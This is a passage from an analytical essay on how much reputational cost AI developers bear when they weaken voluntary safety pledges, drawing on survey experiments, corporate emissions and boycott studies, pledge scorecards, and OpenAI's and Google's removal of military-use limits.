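The table's most striking figure is the 65% approval for a president who threatened to send troops, received new information and stayed out, which was higher than approval for the president who had never made a threat. Levy and colleagues took this treatment from *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012). In that experiment, 39% approved of the president who backed down on new information, against 33% for the one who never got involved, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Both experiments suggest that a good reason can remove the penalty for backing down altogether, but the evidence that it earns a leader extra credit is weaker.

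Respondents who received the "new information" version read that the president had learned the change was in America's interest and that military experts agreed with it. Levy and colleagues tested these two claims separately in a smaller follow-up survey. Each reduced the penalty, and new intelligence reduced it slightly more than expert agreement did.

Even a reason with little detail may reduce the penalty for backing down. In *Is There a Trump Effect*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that the penalty shrank, even among the president's political opponents, when he described the retreat as in America's interest.

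Lin-Greenberg, in *Backing up, not backing down* (2019), studied presidents who threaten military force but impose sanctions instead, and argued that the substitute softens the penalty for not following through. Corvane could do something similar by replacing its promise of outside testing with a promise to test internally and publish the results. Supporters of the old pledge would then have to explain why the new one is worse, which is harder than pointing out that a promise has disappeared.

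These findings probably exaggerate how well excuses work for companies. The vignettes present the new information as fact, and nobody in them disputes it. When a real developer explains a change, former employees and rival companies may give a less flattering account, and readers have to decide which to believe.

### Companies and hypocrisy

In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), the marketing researchers Wagner, Lutz and Weitz had consumers read about a company whose conduct conflicted with its statements on social responsibility. People saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the bad conduct than after it. In another experiment, the company reduced the damage by "inoculating" people, or preparing them in advance for unfavorable information about it.

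The order of events puts AI developers at a disadvantage, since a pledge always comes before the conduct it covers. A firm may also end up worse off for making a statement than if it had said nothing, which is another example of an audience cost, here in a commercial setting.

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites for gaining a good name through a false signal. Someone who condemns a kind of behavior implies that they do not engage in it. In the paper's experiments, people judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied outright about their own behavior. But they did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something while admitting that they did it.

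On this account, Corvane harms itself more if it has spent years criticizing rivals for releasing untested models than if it has merely published a testing policy. Openly revising the pledge should also do less harm than breaking it while it is still on the website, because the company stops sending the signal before it changes its conduct. It will still have benefited from the old signal, and people who chose Corvane because of it may feel cheated. Jordan and colleagues studied individuals, so applying their findings to companies is an extrapolation.

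In survey experiments on national climate pledges, people used the pledge as a reference point for judging later policy. A very high target reduced support for ambitious policies that missed it, while a low target made modest policies look good enough. A developer that expects people to judge it this way has a reason to promise little, and the public may then be satisfied when it does little.

### Whether pledges reduce the demand for regulation

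Companies may also make pledges to avoid regulation. According to the political economist Neil Malhotra, a firm can go beyond what the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that the problem is being dealt with, so that costly new rules seem unnecessary (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2019).

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded when told about voluntary environmental programs that firms had joined. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part.

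A later test on the general public found much less of an effect. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) describes experiments about Coca-Cola and Walmart that used real company pledges and proposed bills. The researchers also repeated the earlier study of industry-wide programs. They found no effect in their full sample. Among people who passed a check on whether they had taken in the key information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, and the drop was only marginally significant.

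The newer results are a good reason to doubt that corporate pledges do much to calm ordinary voters. They do not settle whether pledges calm activists and officials, whom Malhotra and colleagues studied separately and who have more influence on legislation.

If pledges hold off regulation, but only when almost every developer joins, then one developer's retreat could expose the whole industry to regulation. Other developers would have a reason to press it to keep its word. But once it had left, they would gain less from their own pledges, so some might weaken theirs too. None of these experiments tested whether demand for regulation changes when a company withdraws a pledge.

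### From survey answers to a developer's losses

Every respondent in a vignette experiment reads about the reversal, so q, the chance that audiences notice, is fixed at one. These experiments record reactions within minutes, so they do not measure d, the rate at which the loss fades. They give only a rough indication of L, the initial loss, in points of approval instead of dollars.

It is uncertain how much a loss of approval would reduce a developer's revenue. Disapproving of a fictional president in a survey takes one click, while leaving a chatbot means learning to use another and perhaps losing saved conversations. Many people who say in a survey that they disapprove will do nothing. But the reaction of a few dozen engineers can badly hurt a developer, and a survey of the general public would not capture it.

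These experiments all concern presidents, consumer companies or individuals, so their results may not apply to AI developers. A more direct test would use a real developer and a real revision. Every participant would read the company's current policy, and a random half would also read the older, stronger version and learn that the company had replaced it. Since both halves would know the current policy, any difference in how they judged the company would be a response to the change. Other groups could read that the company made the change because of competition or because of new evidence about risk, or could be given no reason.

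Participants could then choose between a free month of that company's product and a free month of a rival's, so those who preferred the first product would have to give it up to act on principle. Researchers should contact them again after three months to see what they were still using. They could also measure support for regulation. *Greenwashing and Public Demand for Government Regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) did this in an experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters that included accusations of greenwashing against firms. To estimate q, researchers could give another group an ordinary week's technology news that included the revision, then ask what they remembered.

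These experiments would need large samples. With about 370 people in each group, as in Levy and colleagues' survey, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly ten percentage points. For the same chance of detecting a five-point difference, they would need nearly 1,600 in each group. A five-point difference in disapproval could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users if even a small part of it led to cancellations.

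### Competition as the reason

Suppose Corvane weakens its testing pledge and explains that its competitors release models faster because they test less. The experiments give it some reason to expect that its reputation won't suffer much. People forgive a change of course when they hear a sensible reason, and they seem to judge someone less harshly for breaking a promise not to act than for failing to carry out a threat.

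But the reasons that worked for presidents concerned the audience's own interest. Americans share in America's interest, and the president's experts agreed with him. Corvane's customers do not obviously share its interest in keeping up with rivals. Competition also hardly counts as "new information", because Corvane knew it had competitors when it made the pledge. If Nomikos is right about competence, people may ask why the company made a pledge that it would withdraw because of a foreseeable event.

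Corvane would do better to argue that the public loses when a careful developer falls behind careless ones. That turns a commercial reason into one about the audience's safety, the kind of reinterpretation Schelling advised. The argument would be even more persuasive if independent experts agreed. Customers who already like the product would probably accept it, and I expect the immediate penalty among them would be small.

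The effect on later promises is likely to be worse. In Levy and colleagues' survey, new information restored the president's approval after he broke a promise to stay out, but it only modestly repaired belief in his future commitments. Competition is an especially damaging reason because it will also apply to the next pledge. Anyone who accepts it learns that Corvane keeps its promises only while its rivals show restraint. A developer that states this condition in the pledge, as Anthropic now does in its pause commitment, is closer to Jordan and colleagues' honest hypocrite. It gives up some of the credit for making a firm promise but has less to lose when it invokes the exception.

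## Counts of abandoned corporate pledges and what followed

Outside an experiment, people can punish a broken promise only if they notice it, and the well-known cases leave out those nobody noticed. To estimate the usual penalty, researchers need a list of every company that made a certain kind of promise, including those nobody wrote about. Such a list exists for climate targets. Researchers have also counted what happened after pollution cases and boycotts, and some have begun to score AI developers.

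### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, took their list of targets from CDP, the largest collection of companies' own climate reports. They kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. That left 1,041 companies with a target ending in 2020.

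| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before the final results were due, without having met it, but still reported to CDP on other things. Some of these companies had moved to a more ambitious target with a later date. Others seem to have dropped the target once they expected to miss it. For targets on total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the company's own figures, and 63% of those companies would have missed their target. The pandemic explains little of the pattern, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

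Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure, and 16 of the 26 did so in plain words such as "missed".

The researchers then checked whether companies that missed their targets were penalized. They looked at share prices and trading volume over the three days around the release of the results, the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, the tone of media coverage, and environmental scores from rating agencies. The companies that failed did not do significantly worse than those that succeeded on any of these measures. In further tests, the researchers found no sign that investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports, or that people were excusing companies because their targets were ambitious or because of the pandemic. The only penalty they found was that the rating agency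 MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

Media sentiment had improved after companies announced the same targets, and so had their environmental scores from two rating agencies. Share prices did not react to the announcements either, so investors seem to have ignored the targets throughout, while journalists and raters gave companies credit for the promises but did not check the results.

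Companies announce targets when they want attention, and they send journalists press releases. Failures come with no such announcement, so someone has to remember the target for years, find the right line in a long report and calculate whether the company met it. All 12 companies that issued a press release about meeting their target got coverage, while the media covered only three failures, all at companies that had admitted them in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it. Anthropic takes a similar risk by keeping a public log of changes.

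If q, the chance that audiences notice, were 3 in 88, the fear of losing business would deter very little. Corvane's expected loss would fall from $900 million to $34 million even if nobody ever forgot, so it would readily drop the pledge for a gain of $200 million.

The sample is too small to show what happens when people do notice. News headlines mentioned Kraft Heinz's and FedEx's failures. Over the following two weeks or so, their shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2% more than expected, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the next year. But if a typical company's shares move by 2% a day for company-specific reasons, they will drift by about 7% over the twelve trading days measured, so both falls could be chance. Random price movements also limit the main result. With 88 failures, a test of three-day returns would reliably detect an average fall of about 1%, or $500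 million for a company worth $50 billion, but could easily miss a smaller one.

q is probably much higher for AI developers, because there are only a few of them and specialists compare each new version of their policies with the last. In the climate sample, companies whose emissions attracted more press coverage met their targets more often and let fewer disappear, though they may have differed in other ways. Countries with mandatory environmental disclosure had lower success rates because more targets disappeared there. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropping a target may hurt a company less than missing it under scrutiny. California's SB 53 gives AI developers much the same incentive.

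### Whom a pledge protects

Even people who notice may have no reason to take their business elsewhere. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, tested this on companies that had broken environmental laws. They measured how much market value each company lost when the news came out, then subtracted its legal penalties to estimate the damage to its reputation. If Corvane lost $100 million in market value and investors expected penalties of $80 million, the reputational loss would be $20 million.

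The companies' losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the paper, describes a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.7% when an allegation was first reported. In cases with known penalties, fines and clean-up costs averaged 2.3% of the company's market value, but its shares fell by only 0.6%. When the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero.

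The same researchers had earlier found very different results for fraud, where lost reputation made up more than 90% of the penalty that companies bore. A company that cheats its customers or investors will need them again, and they will demand better terms or go elsewhere. But the customers of a steelworks that poisons a river still get the same steel. Karpoff drew the same distinction in a later review of research on corporate misconduct, writing that companies lose reputation when they harm those they trade with but lose little when they harm third parties.

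Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the environmental analysis on newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty. Share prices fell by even less than in the earlier sample. That sample ended before social media and most sustainable investing, both of which could have made polluters' reputations easier to damage.

Some AI pledges protect the developer's customers. A developer that promises not to train its models on private conversations, and then does, harms those customers, and Karpoff's findings suggest they would punish it. Safety frameworks, however, mostly protect third parties. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have been customers of its developer.

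Customers could also be among the victims, but they can't protect themselves by leaving. Someone who stops buying an unreliable car is safer, but cancelling a chatbot subscription because its maker has stopped testing for biological risks doesn't reduce the customer's danger, since the model is still on sale to everyone else. Cancelling is a protest on behalf of the public, and people tend to be less dependable about such protests than about protecting themselves.

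A developer also trades with its staff. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of the developer's pause commitment loses part of that bargain when the company weakens it. Business customers also have a stake if they build products on the developer's model and would have to answer for its failures. By Karpoff's reasoning, a developer that weakens a safety pledge should worry more about these two groups than about ordinary subscribers.

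Karpoff and colleagues measured the cost of harmful conduct, whether or not the company had promised to avoid it, so their work does not isolate an audience cost.

### How boycotts win concessions

Activists call boycotts partly to get a company's customers to act on behalf of third parties. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a summary in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Later counts were lower. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives about 25% for 133 boycotts from the same years, and Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) gives about 22% for 210 boycotts of large companies.

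The true rate is probably even lower, because most of these samples omit boycotts that no newspaper mentioned, and the targets of those boycotts have little reason to give in.

Boycotts do not seem to change companies' behavior through lost sales. The typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue", King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* He and his colleagues also found that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought no differently from those who had not supported it, according to Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* The number of people who sign up to campaigns such as QuitGPT, the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, may therefore overstate how many change what they buy.

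Press coverage matters more. King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already been slipping. His later study found that a target's shares fell by about 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Some of that fall may be due to the company's other troubles, since newspapers write more about a boycott when the company has them. Unlike the pollution cases, many of the boycotts concerned people the company dealt with directly, because they were over labor disputes, racial discrimination or consumer complaints.

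Managers facing a boycott can publicize their company's good works, which is easier than conceding. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases about good works, such as donations and environmental programs, in the six months before and after a boycott. Across 221 targets, the average rose from 2.4 to 3.4, while at similar companies that were not boycotted it fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of such releases. The companies were trying to dilute the bad news, and none of the releases mentioned the boycott. The companies did not announce larger donations than before.

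A developer criticized for weakening a testing pledge could try to repair its reputation by announcing a grant for safety research. Anyone who judged the power of reputation by such visible efforts would see a strong reaction, even though the pledge would still be as weak as before.

*Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) found that activists were more likely to target companies with a responsible image, because bad behavior stands out more against that image and a famous target brings the cause more publicity. By the same reasoning, a developer that has built its brand on safety should expect closer attention when it revises its pledges than one that promised little.

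Pressure can also work slowly. King, McDonnell and Sarah Soule found that companies targeted by activists often set up a social responsibility committee or began publishing reports on the subject. These steps may begin as gestures, but the committees rarely dissolve, and companies need people who know the subject, sometimes former activists, to write the reports. Between 1993 and 2009, the share of companies with such a committee rose from about 13% to 28%. According to Kellogg Insight, Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories for years, then adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and started auditing the factories. As long as AI developers keep the safety teams they hired to carry out their frameworks, those teams could defend a pledge from inside the company in a similar way.

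### Scores on the White House commitments

No one has tracked the outcomes of a thousand AI pledges, because there have never been that many. The nearest counterpart is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including those that joined later.

The eight commitments are loosely worded, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the original words. One commitment, on research into the risks that AI poses to society, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all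 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

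Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. The highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that generate them and so had little to do.

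A company that scores zero may still have kept its pledge, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. For example, a company has good reason not to describe its defenses against theft in detail. The scores can also be generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

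Every company scored the point for reporting what its models can do. Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this because it amounts to advertising. Customers gain much less from a program to catch disloyal employees, and only Anthropic disclosed one. Karpoff's distinction predicts roughly this pattern, though the need for secrecy would produce some of it anyway.

The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Many signatories might have tested their models and published the results even if they had not promised to. The White House set up no system for checking compliance, and until someone built a scorecard two years later, a signatory that did nothing could expect to go unnoticed.

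### Whether a low grade changes conduct

Other groups now grade developers regularly. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting whistleblowers.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
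|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. It told four of the other five companies to publish a full safety framework. The fifth, xAI, had little to weaken because the reviewers considered its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding". Weakening is therefore the norm among the graded companies whose pause pledges had any substance. The comparable figure for emissions targets is 39%, if every target that disappeared counts as a failure.

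Somebody noticed each of these four weakenings, which supports the view that q is high for leading developers. But the weakenings had little effect on the grades. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment between the two editions and kept both its C+ and first place, although the reviewers urged it to reverse the change. The grades draw on 37 indicators, so no single pledge counts for much, and a company that weakens its pledges can still come first if its rivals have weakened theirs too.

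There is little sign that low grades lead companies to improve. Of the five companies with a D or D- in winter, one improved in summer, one stayed the same and three did worse. Changes in grade are an imperfect guide to conduct because the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents between the two rounds. Meta, which improved, had published a more detailed framework, but the institute links the recent wave of frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

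Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told reporters that its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it, after almost no interest at first, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Answering a questionnaire is a small concession, and Tegmark has an interest in the index being influential. Five companies took part in July, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported the same number for the previous edition.

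Developers also have grounds for dismissing a bad grade. Axios notes that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights, because the businesses using those models can add their own safety controls.

Grades may help campaigners more than they directly influence companies. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The research drew on interviews with companies and civil society groups and on internal documents from the organization behind the index. It suggested that the index helped social movements by giving them clear, newsworthy information. A yearly index of climate targets might have provided similar information about the 320 targets that disappeared without news coverage.

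## Two dropped limits on military use, at OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2025

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted its published ban on "military and warfare" uses of its AI, and in February 2025, Google deleted its published promise not to build AI weapons. News outlets reported both deletions within two days, unlike the disappearance of the climate targets. Neither company restored the old wording, and both now supply AI to the American armed forces.

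### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the whole page. In the new version, it told users not to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. The company said it wanted the document to be "clearer" and "more readable". It did not announce that it had dropped the military ban, and it changed so much else that a casual reader would probably have missed the deletion.

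Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* reported the change. The news site had already asked OpenAI in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban, and OpenAI would not say. Some custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform suggested that American military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork, so the ban may have had little effect even before OpenAI removed it.

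OpenAI's explanation shifted within days. Spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, now that ordinary users around the world could build their own versions of ChatGPT. He would not say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. In a later statement, added to The Intercept's article on January 16, he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The same day, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said at the World Economic Forum that the old policy had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and had seemed to rule out uses that many people would welcome. According to NBC San Diego, the company still banned the use of its tools to harm people, develop weapons, conduct communications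 surveillance or destroy property.

Press attention thus got OpenAI to give a franker reason for the change, but it did not bring the ban back.

The recorded objections came mainly from specialists The Intercept had asked for comment. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, said that the old policy plainly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. She thought this was a large difference because much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, expected OpenAI to support military operations as long as its product was not itself a weapon. She thought that distinction was disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

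The deletion brought OpenAI a few days of critical coverage. No boycott or staff revolt on the scale of Google's in 2018 followed over the next month. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to about 300 million in December 2024. A small loss of customers might not show up in growth that fast, but a large loss is unlikely.

### OpenAI's military work after the change

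In December 2024, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, an American weapons maker, to improve defenses against drones. The following summer it signed a two-year contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Google, Anthropic and xAI signed similar contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for purposes that ranged from logistics to "warfighting". OpenAI's contract would have been hard to reconcile with its old policy.

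Suchman's forecast was fairly accurate. By early 2026, OpenAI was one of several companies to advance in a Pentagon contest for technology that turns a commander's spoken words into instructions for drone swarms, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. This technology is very close to the command systems she had described.

The Pentagon also wanted OpenAI's product to refuse fewer requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in an amendment to OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says it rejected that wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

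In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, which set off a customer boycott. Customers had barely reacted when OpenAI deleted its ban on military work in 2024. OpenAI had weakened its pledge well before it made the agreement, but people still objected to the work itself.

### Google's staff win a promise

Google's pledge began as a concession to its employees. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze video from surveillance drones. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

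On June 1, Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek another contract when the current one expired in 2019. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes the news site Gizmodo, which had three sources for its account of the meeting. Greene reportedly said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been "terrible for the company".

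This evidence is unusually direct because an executive named the backlash as the reason for a change of course, although someone facing angry employees has an obvious motive to tell them they were heard. Google also gave up money. Its executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.2% of the roughly $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2018.

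When the protest started, Google had no written list of forbidden applications, though it had disavowed military work and had once used the motto "Don't Be Evil". Most of the damage therefore came from dislike of the work rather than a broken pledge, which makes it more a reputational cost than an audience cost.

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, which it called "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. They included a list of four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

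- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

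Google added that it would go on working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Only the item on overall harm let Google weigh benefits against risks. The other three were flat refusals, but they were open to interpretation and did not clearly exclude even Maven. Google could have said that the principal purpose of software for labeling objects in drone footage is to save analysts' time, and its critics could have replied that the footage helps the military choose targets.

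### Google deletes the list

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced these principles with three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development, and collaboration. It dropped the list of excluded applications. Google added a line at the top of its 2018 announcement saying that it had updated the principles and pointing to the new page. It left the old text underneath, so anyone who found both pages could compare them. But this revision was also quiet, because Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that explained the update, does not mention the deleted list.

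In the new version, Google promises to assess whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 it applied almost the same test, but only to technologies that might cause overall harm. The test now also covers weapons and surveillance. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) notes that Google used to rule out technologies whose purpose violated human rights, and now says it will use due diligence to "align with" them, alongside users' goals and social responsibility. It calls the new reference to human rights almost meaningless.

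Journalists noticed Google's change at once. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by an American privacy group, credits a report that *WIRED* published the same day. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025), Love, Solon and Alba identified the missing passage from screenshots. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to a blog post that did not mention the old promises.

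EPIC called the change a broken promise, and Human Rights Watch (2025) expected it to lead to a "race to the bottom". A February 19 letter to Pichai, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), objected that Google seemed to have reversed a key commitment. Employees raised the subject at a company meeting, where executives answered more than 190 questions from staff. The meeting also covered diversity policy, so not all of the questions were about weapons. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told employees that "a lot has changed since 2018" and that it was good for society for Google to be involved, HR Grapevine (2025) reported.

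Alphabet's stock fell 8%, but The Express Tribune's *Google drops promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance tools* (2025) attributes the drop to weak earnings that Alphabet reported just after the change.

Within a month of the deletion, Google had received a critical letter from Congress, statements from several rights groups and awkward questions from its staff. A year after the deletion, the Pentagon was using Google's Gemini models in a new chatbot service for its personnel. In April 2026, Pichai told a conference that Gemini had 750 million users and that Google's backlog was $240 billion. Customers had clearly not deserted the company, though both figures might have been a little higher if Google had kept its promise.

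### Google's military contracts

Google worked for armed forces and governments at war while the list was in place, and did more such work after deleting it. Most of the dates below come from The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Google and Amazon sign Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for cloud services to the Israeli state |
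| December 2022 | Google wins a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract |
| February 2025 | Google deletes its list of excluded applications |
| July 2025 | Google signs a contract worth up to $200 million for Pentagon prototypes |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil, a chatbot service that runs on Gemini |
| February 2026 | Google withdraws from the drone-swarm contest |
| March 2026 | Google provides Gemini agents for the Pentagon's workforce of three million, on unclassified systems |
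| April 2026 | Google lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks |

The April 2026 agreement allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Another clause adds that the Pentagon should not use Gemini for mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision. Legal experts told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings. Google cannot see what the Pentagon does with the model on classified networks, which are not connected to the public internet.

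More than 580 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified work because they saw no other way to guarantee that Google's AI would not contribute to such harms. They included over 20 directors and vice presidents, and a third of those who signed withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27. The letter reached the press the same day. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military. In public, it said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies doing such work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Four days later, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements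 for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

A Google director resigned in June over the company's military contracts, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an October BBC report that several people had recently resigned from Google DeepMind or were about to.

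The reasons people gave for leaving Google DeepMind bear on whether the old promise still mattered. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, quit in October over the Pentagon contract and Project Nimbus. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes her objection to military work as moral, and she might well have quit even if Google had never made a promise. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, says he left partly because powerful people failed to keep their promises on AI ethics under pressure. His departure is a clearer example of an audience cost, though one researcher's account cannot show how many colleagues felt the same. Turner also says that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that Google's principles "haven't changed".

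The protesters did win a concession on speech. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce a contract clause barring them from criticizing it after they left. Liguori had already spoken out despite the clause and the risk of a lawsuit. Google conceded nothing on the contracts they were protesting, but its former employees in Britain can now describe such decisions more freely, which may make it easier for outsiders to notice the next one.

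### Whether circumstances had changed

OpenAI argued that banning all military use also excluded harmless and useful work, such as helping DARPA with cybersecurity tools. This is a fair criticism of the old wording, but OpenAI could have kept the ban and listed exceptions, as Google did in 2018 with veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. Instead, OpenAI deleted the general rule and kept only the parts about weapons and harm, so the change allowed far more military work than the example it gave.

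Google gave broader reasons in its 2025 post. It said that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and international bodies had since written common standards for it. It also described a global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies that share their values should help support national security.

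The point about general-purpose technology is partly right. In 2018 Google could judge a project like Maven by what its engineers were building. Now a customer can use the same Gemini model to draft emails or plan an attack, so a rule against building certain applications restricts less. But Google had foreseen part of this problem, because its 2018 principles listed whether it was providing general-purpose tools or developing something custom-made as a factor to consider. It could have responded to the change in technology with a new rule about what customers may do.

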